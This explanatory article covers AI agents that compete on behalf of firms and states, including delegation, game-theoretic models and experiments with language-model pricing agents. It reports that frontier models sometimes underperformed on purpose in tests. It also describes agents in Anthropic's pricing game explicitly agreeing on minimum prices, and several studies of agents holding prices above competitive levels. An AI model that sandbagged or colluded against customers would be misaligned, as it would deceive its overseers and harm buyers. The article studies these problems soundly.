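# AI agents as competitors: delegated contests between firms and between states

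## What does it mean for an AI agent to compete for a firm or a state?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions itself, such as posting a price, sending an offer or running code. Firms have begun to give agents work that involves competing with rivals, and researchers have tested agents in the role of governments. In these settings, what an agent achieves for its owner depends on what another owner's agent does.

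The simplest example is an old Amazon listing, though the programs involved were far cruder than today's agents. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), by the biologist Michael Eisen and reprinted by the AI Incident Database, describes two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, who each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, and left the pricing to a program. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The two factors multiply to about 1.268, so both prices rose by roughly 27 per cent a day. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If the climb began near those prices, it had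 lasted about seven weeks.

Each pricing rule makes some sense on its own. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that the second did not own the book and needed a higher price to cover buying the other copy if an order came in. The $23 million price resulted from the two rules interacting, and neither seller chose it.

### Principals, delegation and contests

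The booksellers were principals. A principal is the firm, state or person an agent acts for. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from ordinary software by who decides the next step. An economist who uses a search engine to find papers refines the queries and does the thinking, whereas a research agent takes a request in plain words, searches, evaluates what it finds, searches again and writes the report.

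A principal delegates by transferring a decision to an agent, within instructions and limits the principal sets. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, and that somebody has to answer for the outcome. They also ask whether anyone can undo the delegated act. Nobody can recall an executed trade the way a user can delete a draft email. Competitive moves are often harder to undo than they look. If a shop withdraws a price after an hour, a rival may already have responded to it.

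Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which a human agent has their own interests and neglects the principal's. Tomašev and his co-authors think that most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they note that frontier models have sometimes underperformed on purpose in controlled tests. A more ordinary problem is that instructions are incomplete. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare them to a contract, which nobody can write to cover every eventuality. Shahidi and colleagues trace the problem to two causes: the principal cannot fully say what it wants, and the agent misreads what the principal did say. Better models should reduce the misreading, but principals may still leave things out, as both booksellers did when they didn't tell their programs what a book about flies could plausibly cost.

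In a contest, several principals want things they cannot all have, so each one's result depends on what the others do. Two shops after the same customer are in a contest, and so are two states that claim the same strait. A contest makes an agent's instructions harder to write, because the principal has to plan for situations that a rival will create, perhaps deliberately.

### Degrees of delegation

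A principal can delegate a decision to different degrees. Engineers have graded automation this way for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. Four degrees are enough for contests.

| Degree | What the agent does | What the person does | Place of the person |
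|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Reports a rival's price cut and suggests a response | Decides, and changes the price | In the loop |
| Proposes for approval | Prepares a new price | Approves or rejects it before it takes effect | In the loop |
| Acts under supervision | Changes the price at once | Watches, and can stop the agent | On the loop |
| Acts alone | Changes the price at once | Learns of it afterwards, if at all | Out of the loop |

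With a human in the loop, an action takes effect only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts unless a supervising person stops it. A human is out of the loop when no person can approve or stop the individual action in time.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a finer scale based on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The approver is easy to confuse with the person in the second row of the table. According to the ARC summary, an agent at the approver level asks for approval only in specified risk scenarios and otherwise goes ahead.

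Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run all day unattended. Amazon's Seller Assistant, an agent for merchants on the company's site, is an example. It either recommends a price change or makes one, depending on the seller's permissions, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Upgrades Seller Assistant With AI Automation*. The same software can therefore belong in different rows of the table for different sellers. A later section covers how free that choice remains once a rival has moved down the table.

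A supervisor who is formally on the loop may also be out of it in practice. Either bookseller could have logged in on any day and stopped the price climb, but for weeks neither was looking. Speed can put even an attentive supervisor out of the loop. Someone with an hour to react to each price change is on the loop, but if the next change comes before they can judge the last one, they are out of it, even though no setting has changed. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect this to be common. They argue that because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people will have to set limits beforehand.

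### Payoffs and equilibria

In game theory, a payoff is what a player gets from a given combination of everyone's choices. For a seller, it is profit. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple market in which two sellers offer the same item, which costs them nothing to supply. Each sets a whole-number price from 2 to 10. The cheaper seller makes the only sale, and a random draw settles ties. For simplicity, suppose each seller can choose only 10 or 6, and both choose once, at the same time. Seller A's expected profit comes first in each cell.

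| | B charges 10 | B charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 10** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A charges 6** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B charges 10, A earns 5 by charging 10 and 6 by charging 6. If B charges 6, A earns nothing by charging 10 and 3 by charging 6. The low price is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both charge 6 and earn 3, although each would have earned 5 if both had charged 10. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, after a story of two suspects who each confess to improve their own position and end up with longer sentences than if both had kept silent.

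Both sellers charging 6 is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. This holds only because the sellers are restricted to two prices. If they could choose any price in the range, a seller who expected the other to charge 6 would do better charging 5, and the undercutting would end only at 2, the lowest price allowed. The pricing experiments use the Nash equilibrium price of a single round as the competitive price, and measure lost competition by how far prices rise above it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, note that the competitive price equals the cost of supply when the goods are identical and is higher than cost when they differ. A seller with a distinctive product keeps some customers even when it charges slightly more.

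Other contests have different payoffs. In a military crisis, the worst result for both states may be that neither backs down, so standing firm is the better choice only if the other side backs down. This game has two equilibria in which one state stands firm and the other backs down, and each state wants to convince the other that it will stand firm.

Most of these contests also last longer than one round, which changes the analysis a good deal. Return to the sellers who can choose 10 or 6, and suppose each charges 10 for as long as the other does but goes to 6 for good once the other has undercut. A seller who undercuts earns 6 instead of 5 now, and 3 instead of 5 in every later round. Let δ be the weight that the seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping the high price pays if

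5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + 3δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. For programs that reprice every few minutes the next round is so close that δ is nearly 1, and impatience is hardly an obstacle. Economists speak of tacit collusion when sellers hold prices above the competitive price without any agreement.

A known last round should in theory undo this arrangement. Sellers have nothing to lose by undercutting in the last round, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The market of Hillenbrand and colleagues lasts exactly 50 rounds, but each seller commits beforehand to a pricing program that cannot treat the last round differently from the others. The researchers computed the expected profit for every pairing of the 67,068 distinct programs the rules allow and found that any price from 2 to 10, held throughout, can be a Nash equilibrium.

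As Bichler and colleagues point out, the theory establishes which outcomes players can sustain, but not which one a particular pair will reach. Finding that out requires running the agents against each other, so much of the evidence on AI agents in contests comes from experiments.

Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that AI agents could read each other's source code before they act. A program could then cooperate only with programs that contain the same rule. Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can make cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Rival firms may not be willing to show each other their code, however.

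### Fixed rules, learning algorithms and language models

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules, and tools of this kind are still widely used. Hillenbrand and colleagues imitate commercial dashboards on which a merchant picks one pricing rule for when its offer holds the "Buy Box" and another for when it has lost it. The Buy Box is a prominent slot that, in their version, goes to the cheapest seller. The merchant also chooses what happens when the price reaches the top or bottom of its permitted range. A ceiling would have stopped the book's price from rising above the limit its seller had set. Citing a 2023 study, Hillenbrand and colleagues describe rule-based tools as far more common in online retail than tools that learn, though that evidence predates the newest agents.

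A learning algorithm starts without such a rule. It tries prices, records the profits and shifts towards the prices that earned the most. Some versions, such as Q-learning, also estimate how the current price will affect later profits. Learning from scratch is slow. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, markets of algorithms that saw only their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle. At one price change a minute, that would take between ten weeks and nineteen years.

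An agent built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has already been trained on a vast amount of text when it enters the market. It takes its goal from written instructions, so nobody has to translate the goal into a formula first. Hadfield and Koh give the example of an agent told to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. In one set-up that Bichler and colleagues tested, the model receives a summary of past results and its own earlier notes on plans and insights, then updates its pricing. Such an agent can state a guess about its rival in words and act on it. For instance, it might decide against a profitable price cut because the rival would probably cut its price in turn. The learning algorithms also adapt, but only by applying a fixed formula to past results.

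It is less clear how much the written reasoning explains. For the same set-up, the researchers built a simple search procedure that stays close to its previous prices, favours those that were recently profitable and rarely tries higher ones. They report that this procedure accounts for the model's behaviour. Someone who reads only the agent's notes may therefore credit it with more strategy than is needed to explain its prices.

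Some agents combine these categories. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace for testing agents, the model Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its own repricing program. The program calculated freight and tariff costs for each route and undercut visible competitors only where that left a margin of 15 per cent. The language model therefore designed the policy, and a fixed rule carried it out. One reason for such arrangements is that asking a language model for every price is expensive.

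### What exists in late 2026

Some agents of this kind are already commercially available. In *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (2026), Amazon vice president Mary Beth Westmoreland announced on 23 September that the assistant, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, can now carry out continuous "workflows". These monitor conditions such as competitors' prices and respond even when the seller is not logged in, within limits the seller sets and with a record of every action. She reports that the assistant has hundreds of thousands of active users, who accept its recommendations more than 90 per cent of the time. Both figures come from Amazon and describe the assistant as a whole, so they do not show how many sellers let it change prices unattended. Sellers could be accepting the recommendations because they are good or because they approve them without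 paying attention.

Researchers have tested much more than this in simulation. In a study published in October 2026, Bichler and colleagues pitted language-model agents against learning algorithms and each other in markets with no real customers. Researchers have also simulated crises in which models act for rival states.

Anything beyond that is conjecture. In *AI is the Strategy*, Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) coin the term "synthetic competition" for a stage at which AI-led firms compete at machine speed without direct human control. They illustrate how firms might get there with a real start-up that sells automated sales agents and a hypothetical account of how an airline like Ryanair might gradually hand over its operations to AI.

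An economy of agents is also largely a forecast. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues describe linked digital markets in which agents transact with one another. They classify these markets by whether they are designed on purpose or emerge as firms adopt agents, and by whether their boundary with the human economy is sealed or permeable. They expect a vast and permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless there is a change of course. No single actor controls how permeable it is, so a firm that keeps its own agents apart does little to seal off the rest.

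Hadfield and Koh argue against analysing such an economy with the existing models of human buyers and sellers, partly because they found too little evidence on how AI agents behave. Some of the weak test results they cite come from 2024 models and are out of date. Their other argument, which does not depend on those results, is that when many agents respond to one another, even slight differences from human behaviour can lead to large differences in the outcome.

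## Why would a firm or a state let an agent compete for it?

A principal might hand a competitive decision to an agent because the agent decides better than its own staff, or about as well for less money. It might also delegate to change what rivals do. A rival who faces a stubborn agent will plan differently from one who faces a principal known to compromise. Delegating to influence rivals doesn't require a capable agent, and can benefit the principal even when the agent's judgement is no better than its own.

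### Better or cheaper decisions

An agent can make routine decisions more cheaply than a person. Amazon's assistant can respond to a competitor's price while the seller is asleep, and few small merchants could pay someone to do that. For larger decisions, such as which technology to invest in, the quality of the decision matters far more than the cost of making it.

Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested that quality by having language models play Back Bay Battery, a business game common in MBA courses. The player runs a fictional battery maker for eight years. At the start, about 80 per cent of revenue comes from an established technology and the rest from an emerging one. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a limited research budget. Sales of the older technology drop around year four whatever the player does, and the newer one pays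 off only after several years of steady investment. A player who makes losses three years running, or whose sales fall far short of forecast, is fired.

A program gave each model the information a student would see and asked for 14 numbers and an explanation each year. The researchers changed the names of the company, its technologies and its customers to stop models from recalling published solutions. Four of the six models they asked could describe the game in detail under its real name, but none could say anything useful about the disguised version.

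The researchers scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the newer technology. They rescaled each measure so that the worst run got 0 and the best got 1, then averaged the three. They compared the runs with the first attempts of 249 MBA students, who made an average total profit of $62.1 million.

The earliest models, such as GPT-3.5, did much worse than the students. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored highest, followed by o4-mini (April 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all above the student average. Several flagship models scored below it: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in runs from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 in runs from that December. Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline among newer models. But age can't be the whole explanation, because o3 and o4-mini have the same version date, 16 April 2025,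 and only o4-mini beat the student average.

GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made high profits but invested little in the newer technology. They also tended to be dismissed early, though they still favoured the old business in an easier version of the game without dismissals. It is not clear that this is bad strategy, because the prompt did not specify what to maximise, and two thirds of the score depends on revenue. An owner who wanted only cash from those eight years would have less reason to object to GPT-5's choices.

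The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers told the models to focus on the newer technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly, but models such as o3-mini overspent on it and lost the job much sooner. Later models generally did better than earlier ones under this prompt, though the average score fell.

The benchmark's only rivals are news items and downward pressure on prices, so it does not test how a model handles an opponent who responds. As *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) objects, a simulation has a known payoff structure, whereas real strategy involves outcomes that nobody has yet determined. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, and the ranking moved so much within that year that I would not expect it to hold for current models.

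Other tests found that AI models analysed business problems capably but with particular gaps. Heise online's *AI as boss* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o beat human players of a business game on almost every measure. The virtual board still fired it sooner than any of the students because it adapted badly to shocks such as a simulated pandemic slump. Hosanagar's *AI versus the MBA* reports that AI answers to business-school cases were often strong overall but missed an important stakeholder, a key assumption or an implementation problem. Allen and McDonald also cite a 2023 field experiment at Boston Consulting Group. On a case chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct recommendation, yet their write-ups scored higher. A principal who judges an agent by how well it argues may therefore delegate the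 wrong decisions to it.

In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) asks when a firm should let an AI system make a strategic decision and when it should use the system only as an adviser. He builds on an economic theory that defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices needed to guide all the others. In this theory, a strategist can add value by making a better individual choice or by getting the firm's other choices to fit together. An adviser can do either only if the managers follow its advice.

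In one of Gans's illustrations, managers follow the AI's advice on supply chains with probability 0.85, because it can demonstrate the savings from past data, but follow its advice on entering a new market, where it has less data, with probability 0.4. Giving the AI formal authority adds little in the supply-chain case, since managers would mostly have followed its advice anyway, and adds more in the new market. Gans concludes that handing over control probably helps most at intermediate levels of data, where the AI is already useful but managers still doubt it.

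Gans assumes these probabilities and calls the paper a thought experiment, but it helps explain why a firm may get good advice from an agent and still not delegate to it. Amazon reports that sellers already accept more than 90 per cent of its assistant's recommendations. If so, the main gain from letting the assistant act alone is speed. A later section discusses how far rivals' speed then forces a firm to drop its own review.

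### Strategic lock-in

An agent that performs well can cause a different problem over time. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* models an industry in which every firm delegates its choice of business model to an AI agent. Each agent has a catalogue of perhaps billions of possible business models. It predicts what each would earn, selects one, observes the result and updates its predictions. It never observes what the business models it didn't select would have earned.

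Suppose an agent's current business model earns 80 a year, and the agent predicts that an untried one would earn 60, when it would actually earn 120. If the agent expects a trial to cost more than the information is worth, it keeps its current model, earns 80 as predicted, and gets no evidence that it is wrong about the alternative. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium: each agent makes the best choice given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them. The paper proves that its market eventually comes arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium, and that new business models become rare long before the agents have tried everything in their catalogues.

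Profits may stay high throughout. Firms have reason not to imitate each other, so the agents need not drive each other into a price war. A manager could restart the search by adding a business model missing from the catalogue. But a manager whose current business model is profitable enough has no incentive to do so, because a new round of experiments would put those profits at risk.

The model produces this result even though its agents have generous abilities, including very long planning horizons. But it also assumes that people can think of options outside the catalogue and that agents can't, so the special role it finds for managers follows partly from that assumption. Human organisations get stuck in similar ways, as the paper acknowledges. The model doesn't describe an existing industry, since its authors know of no AI system that handles a firm's strategy from end to end. GPT-5's neglect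 of the newer battery technology looks similar but has a different cause, because the game gave it only eight decisions and no long history of success to learn from.

### Commitment through an agent

Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how giving up a choice can be an advantage. A negotiator who cannot make concessions may get a better deal than one who can, provided the other side knows it. A firm or state can put itself in that position by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, or one with its own reasons to hold out. A state that would probably back down in a crisis can make its threat more believable by publicly giving the decision to a commander who is known to be unyielding. Automated nuclear retaliation, covered in a later section, is the extreme case.

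Economists call the use of an agent for this purpose strategic delegation. John Vickers applied the idea to companies in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, developed it further. In their model, two owners who care only about profit each hire a manager. The owners first choose how to reward the managers. The managers then see both contracts and the state of the market, and compete. Each owner rewards a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue:

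α × profit + (1 − α) × revenue = revenue − α × cost.

The manager maximises profit when α = 1. If α is lower, the manager counts only part of the production costs and so sells more aggressively.

Suppose the two firms, A and B, compete by choosing how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. The price is 60 minus total output, and each unit costs 30 to make. If B produces q, A's most profitable output is (30 − q)/2, where 30 is the demand intercept, 60, minus the unit cost. Without delegation, both firms produce 10, the price is 40, and each earns 100.

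A would do better if B believed A would produce 15. B's best reply would be 7.5, and A would earn 112.5. But B has no reason to believe an announcement alone, because B can work out that if it cut its output to 7.5, A's best output would be 11.25.

A can solve this by giving its agent an instruction with α = 0.75. The agent then acts as though a unit cost 22.5 instead of 30, which makes 15 its best reply to an output of 7.5 from B. B sees the instruction and cuts its output.

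But B can also give its agent an aggressive instruction. If each owner keeps choosing the best instruction in response to the other's, both end up at α = 0.8.

| Instructions | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation, or both at α = 1 | 10 and 10 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Only A's agent is aggressive (α = 0.75) | 15 and 7.5 | 37.5 | 112.5 | 56.25 |
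| Both agents are aggressive (α = 0.8) | 12 and 12 | 36 | 72 | 72 |

Neither owner gains by dropping the aggressive instruction alone. If A went back to α = 1 while B stayed at 0.8, A would produce 8 units and earn 64, less than the 72 it earns now. If B's agent were maximising profit, A could earn 112.5 by being aggressive, compared with 100 otherwise. An aggressive instruction is therefore A's better choice in both cases, and the same holds for B. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, because each owner earns 72 instead of the 100 it would earn if both agents maximised profit. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 40 to 36.

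The owners could try to avoid this by ordering their agents to produce exactly 10 units whatever the rival does. A fixed order leaves the other owner nothing to influence, and Fershtman and Judd accept that it would work if the owners knew market conditions in advance. Usually they don't, and they hire a manager partly to respond to changes in demand or cost. Likewise, an AI agent is of little use to a sleeping seller unless it can respond to changes.

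Rivals could also hand both decisions to a shared intermediary, such as a platform, but this may not change the outcome. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) studies when it can, including in two-player contests where rivals spend effort to win a prize, such as research races and lawsuits. In broad classes of these contests, an intermediary that can't punish players for opting out can sustain only the equilibrium they would reach anyway. An intermediary that can punish them could sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

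Strategic delegation also has limits. Fershtman and Judd show that an owner gains nothing by distorting the manager's incentives if the rival does not react. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and as the number of competing firms grows, the best instruction approaches plain profit maximisation. The idea also applies to states. Fershtman and Judd cite earlier work by James Brander and Barbara Spencer in which a government alters its own firms' incentives to make foreign rivals compete less aggressively.

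### Why price competition reverses the result

When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, owners prefer agents who compete less aggressively. A firm can charge more when it expects its rival to charge more, whereas it will usually produce less when it expects its rival to produce more. An owner who wants the rival's price to rise therefore gives its agent a reason to keep prices up. In Fershtman and Judd's model, this means setting α above 1, so that the manager counts more than the full cost of each unit.

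A second example uses numbers chosen to fit their formulas. Each firm sells 33 units, minus one unit for every dollar its own price is above cost, plus half a unit for every dollar its rival's price is above cost. If both agents maximise profit, each charges $22 above cost, sells 22 units and earns its firm $484. If both owners instead have their agents treat each unit as costing $3 more than it does, each agent charges $24 above the actual cost, sells 21 units and earns its firm $504.

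If only one owner tells its agent to compete less aggressively, that owner gains only a little. With the best instruction it earns about $486, while the rival earns about $501 without changing anything. When both owners do it, both are better off, at their customers' expense. Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation makes competition in quantities fiercer and competition in prices more like collusion.

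An owner might therefore want an aggressive agent to decide how much capacity to build and a mild one to set prices. If pricing agents keep prices high, the cause may be instructions their owners had good reason to choose, rather than a fault in the agents.

### Can rivals see the instructions?

Both results require rivals to know what an agent has been told to do. The economist Michael Katz pressed the main objection in 1991, which is that an instruction the rival cannot see does not commit anybody. In the quantity example, suppose A claims to have given its agent the aggressive instruction, and B believes this and produces 7.5. A can then secretly tell its agent to maximise profit, in which case A produces 11.25 and earns about 126.6 instead of 112.5. B foresees this, so it ignores the claim, and both firms go back to producing 10. Showing B the real instruction does not help if A can replace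 it afterwards without B noticing.

In their 1987 paper, Fershtman and Judd defended the assumption that rivals can see a manager's instructions. They argued that firms rarely change managers' contracts, that managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated play, and that owners want the incentives known. These points are reasonable, but their model has only one round of competition, so the argument about learning remains informal.

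Gans thinks AI has an advantage here, at least in quantity competition. He argues that rivals may find an AI system's announcement of a new factory more credible because they expect an algorithm to keep to its rules. He does not derive this from his formal model. It also leaves part of the objection unanswered, because an owner can still rewrite the rules its agent follows. It is also unclear why the advantage would be limited to quantity competition, since under price competition an owner gains from a credible commitment to compete less aggressively.

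In some respects an AI agent's instructions are less visible than a manager's. Listed American companies have to publish how they pay their top executives, and changing a manager's contract takes negotiation. An agent's instructions are usually in a private file that the owner can edit in a minute. Even a rival who read them might not know what to expect, because models respond differently to the same text. When told to focus on the newer battery technology, o3-mini overspent, while GPT-5 barely improved.

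A rival can watch how the agent behaves. An agent that changes prices many times a day reveals far more than a manager who reviews them each quarter, so the learning that Fershtman and Judd had in mind could happen quickly. Watching would still reveal only past behaviour, and the owner might profit from secretly changing the agent's instructions until the rival caught up. To commit more strongly, the owner would need to prove which instructions the agent is running and that the owner can't change them. One proposal, discussed in a later section, is for agents to read each other's code.

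Openness also carries a risk, because a rival who knows exactly how an agent will respond can look for moves that exploit it. In the quantity example, A accepts this risk because B's best response is to cut its output. In a military crisis, an adversary could use the same information to learn how far it can go without triggering a response, so a state may reasonably prefer to keep its agent's instructions secret, even though it loses the commitment.

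## Do pricing agents undercut each other or keep prices high?

Sellers can see each other's prices even when they cannot see the instructions given to each other's agents. If they compete in the same market day after day, each can respond to a rival's price cut, and that alone may keep prices up. In experiments with language models, agents have sometimes undercut each other and sometimes kept prices high, depending on the number of sellers, what each agent can see and which company built the model.

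### How high prices hold without an agreement

As the earlier example with prices of 10 and 6 showed, two sellers can hold a high price if each would punish undercutting for good and gives enough weight, δ, to the next round's profit. How much weight is enough depends on three profits. Suppose each seller earns 50 a round while both charge the high price, 80 in the round when it undercuts, and 20 in every round after that, once both charge the competitive price. Keeping the high price pays if

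50/(1 − δ) ≥ 80 + 20δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 50 ≥ 80 − 60δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. For any three profits, the condition is

δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) / (deviation profit − competitive profit),

where the deviation profit is what a seller earns in the round when it undercuts. The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from undercutting, here 30. The bottom is that gain plus the loss in each later round, here 30 + 30.

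A temporary punishment can also deter undercutting. Two rounds at the competitive price, followed by a return to the high price, are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, because the undercutter gains 30 once and then loses 30 in each of the next two rounds.

Frequent repricing pushes δ very close to 1. For a seller who would accept $1 today in place of $1.10 in a year, δ is 0.91 if prices change once a year, 0.9997 if they change daily, and 0.999998 if they change every ten minutes. The threshold stays at 0.5 because the profits per round shrink in proportion to the length of the round. For this seller, undercutting would be profitable only if the rival took more than seven years to respond.

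Besides being patient, the sellers have to arrive at a high price without discussing it, notice when one of them undercuts it, and expect the others to respond.

### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market until their behaviour settled. Without instructions to cooperate, the programs ended up charging more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices back to the earlier level over several rounds.

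Critics doubted that this would happen in practice, because the programs needed very long training and a rival could exploit them. Some researchers also argued that prices stayed high only because the programs had stopped experimenting before they learned that undercutting is profitable. In a market with identical goods, Bichler and colleagues found that most learning algorithms end up near the competitive price. After 10 million rounds, prices were near that level in 20 of the 21 pairings that excluded an algorithm called UCB. UCB favours prices it has little data on, and when two copies of it competed, their prices stayed close to the highest allowed.

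A language model can set prices without first being trained in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and his co-authors had used. The agents sold similar but not identical products for 300 rounds. Each received both prices, its own sales and its own profit for the last 100 rounds, along with its own earlier notes. Neither was told how demand worked or that its rival was a program, and they could not exchange messages. Each product cost $1 to supply. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged $1.92.

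The researchers tested two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. Both told the agent that its top priority was long-run profit. The "profit" version added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability. The "undercutting" version said that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Over the last 50 rounds, agents with the undercutting version charged $1.69 on average, about halfway between the two benchmarks. Agents with the profit version charged more, and their combined profits came close to the monopoly level.

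These results date from the winter of 2023–24, but the problem persists with newer models. In February 2026 the researchers gave the profit version to GPT-5.2, which charged $1.79 on average, about 22 per cent above the competitive price, although profits rose less than halfway towards the monopoly level.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the GPT-4 simulations to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was $0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost the same amount. An agent's notes therefore influence its prices, but a single sentence changes them by much less than the $0.22 or more by which the agents' prices exceeded the competitive price.

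The agents also responded to each other's price cuts, though weakly. With the profit version, a ten-cent cut by one seller was followed, on average, by a cut of about one cent by the other in the next round. With the undercutting version, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Some of the response persisted in later rounds, and reactions to large cuts may have been stronger than these averages suggest. Still, this punishment is much milder than the one in the theory.

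Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits barely changed the average price, which was $1.685 instead of $1.689. But the agents were not told how strongly to prefer them, so they may still have met the condition above, which holds for every δ from the threshold up to 1.

An owner who chooses the milder instructions may also earn less than a rival. When one agent had the profit version and the other had the undercutting version, both charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent charged less than the other and earned more.

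The pattern extends beyond English and American models. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 in English and Portuguese for a project at Brazil's competition authority. They found prices above the competitive level even when the agents could not communicate, and the language affected the results.

### When agents can talk

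Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought at the same wholesale price and were each supposed to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war would cost everyone their margin and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

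Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Sellers of the same product who undercut each other down to cost would also end up charging the same price, and the post does not give the prices the agents charged.

The post attributes such results partly to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, which makes it easier for them to settle on a common price. This similarity can also make cooperation collapse. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all adopted the same strategy and then all stopped cooperating at the same moment, which hurt them all.

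### What an agent can see

In most of these experiments, agents read a full record of past prices, including the rival's. Bichler and colleagues compared that arrangement with a cheaper one, in which the model runs only once every 25 rounds. Each time, it reads a summary of its own results and assigns a probability to each possible price. A program then draws prices from those probabilities until the model runs again.

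Even with identical goods, where a small price cut wins every customer, two agents with the full record kept prices high. Two agents with the cheaper arrangement soon cut their prices to near the competitive level. Further tests changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Prices stayed high when the agents were asked for probabilities instead of a single price. They fell most when the rival's price was hidden and when a summary replaced the full record. The size of each effect is uncertain because each version was run only five times and results varied widely between runs.

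The agents' notes changed in the same way. When the agents saw the full record and the rival's prices, they discussed the rival in at least 96 per cent of their notes, for instance how to avoid a price war. When they saw summaries instead and the rival's prices were hidden, they discussed the rival in at most 6 per cent.

One run shows how easily a language model agent can get a simple program to raise its price. The program raised its price by one step after any round in which it sold something and lowered it by one step otherwise. From the third round, the model charged the same price as the program, so the two split the customers. The program therefore made a sale every round and kept raising its price, and the model kept matching it. By round 21 both had reached the highest price allowed, and they stayed there.

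An owner has reasons to adopt either arrangement. Over 2,000 rounds against four common learning algorithms, agents with the cheaper arrangement took 71 to 72 per cent of the industry's profit by undercutting the algorithms while they were still experimenting with high prices. The agent with the full record had more trouble against algorithms that could calculate what every possible price would have earned. One of these stayed a step or two below the agent's high price and took 71 per cent of the profit. After about 200 rounds, the agent abandoned its high price and both prices fell.

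### When the sellers differ

Real sellers will rarely use identical agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) started with two copies of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature of the market at a time. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and they showed one agent less of its competitor's price history.

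| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive price |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal data | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger model, one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
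| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the theory. A short-sighted seller gains more from undercutting than it expects to lose later, and a seller who can't see its rival's prices can't tell when to punish undercutting. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not bring prices down. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, though they took longer to settle.

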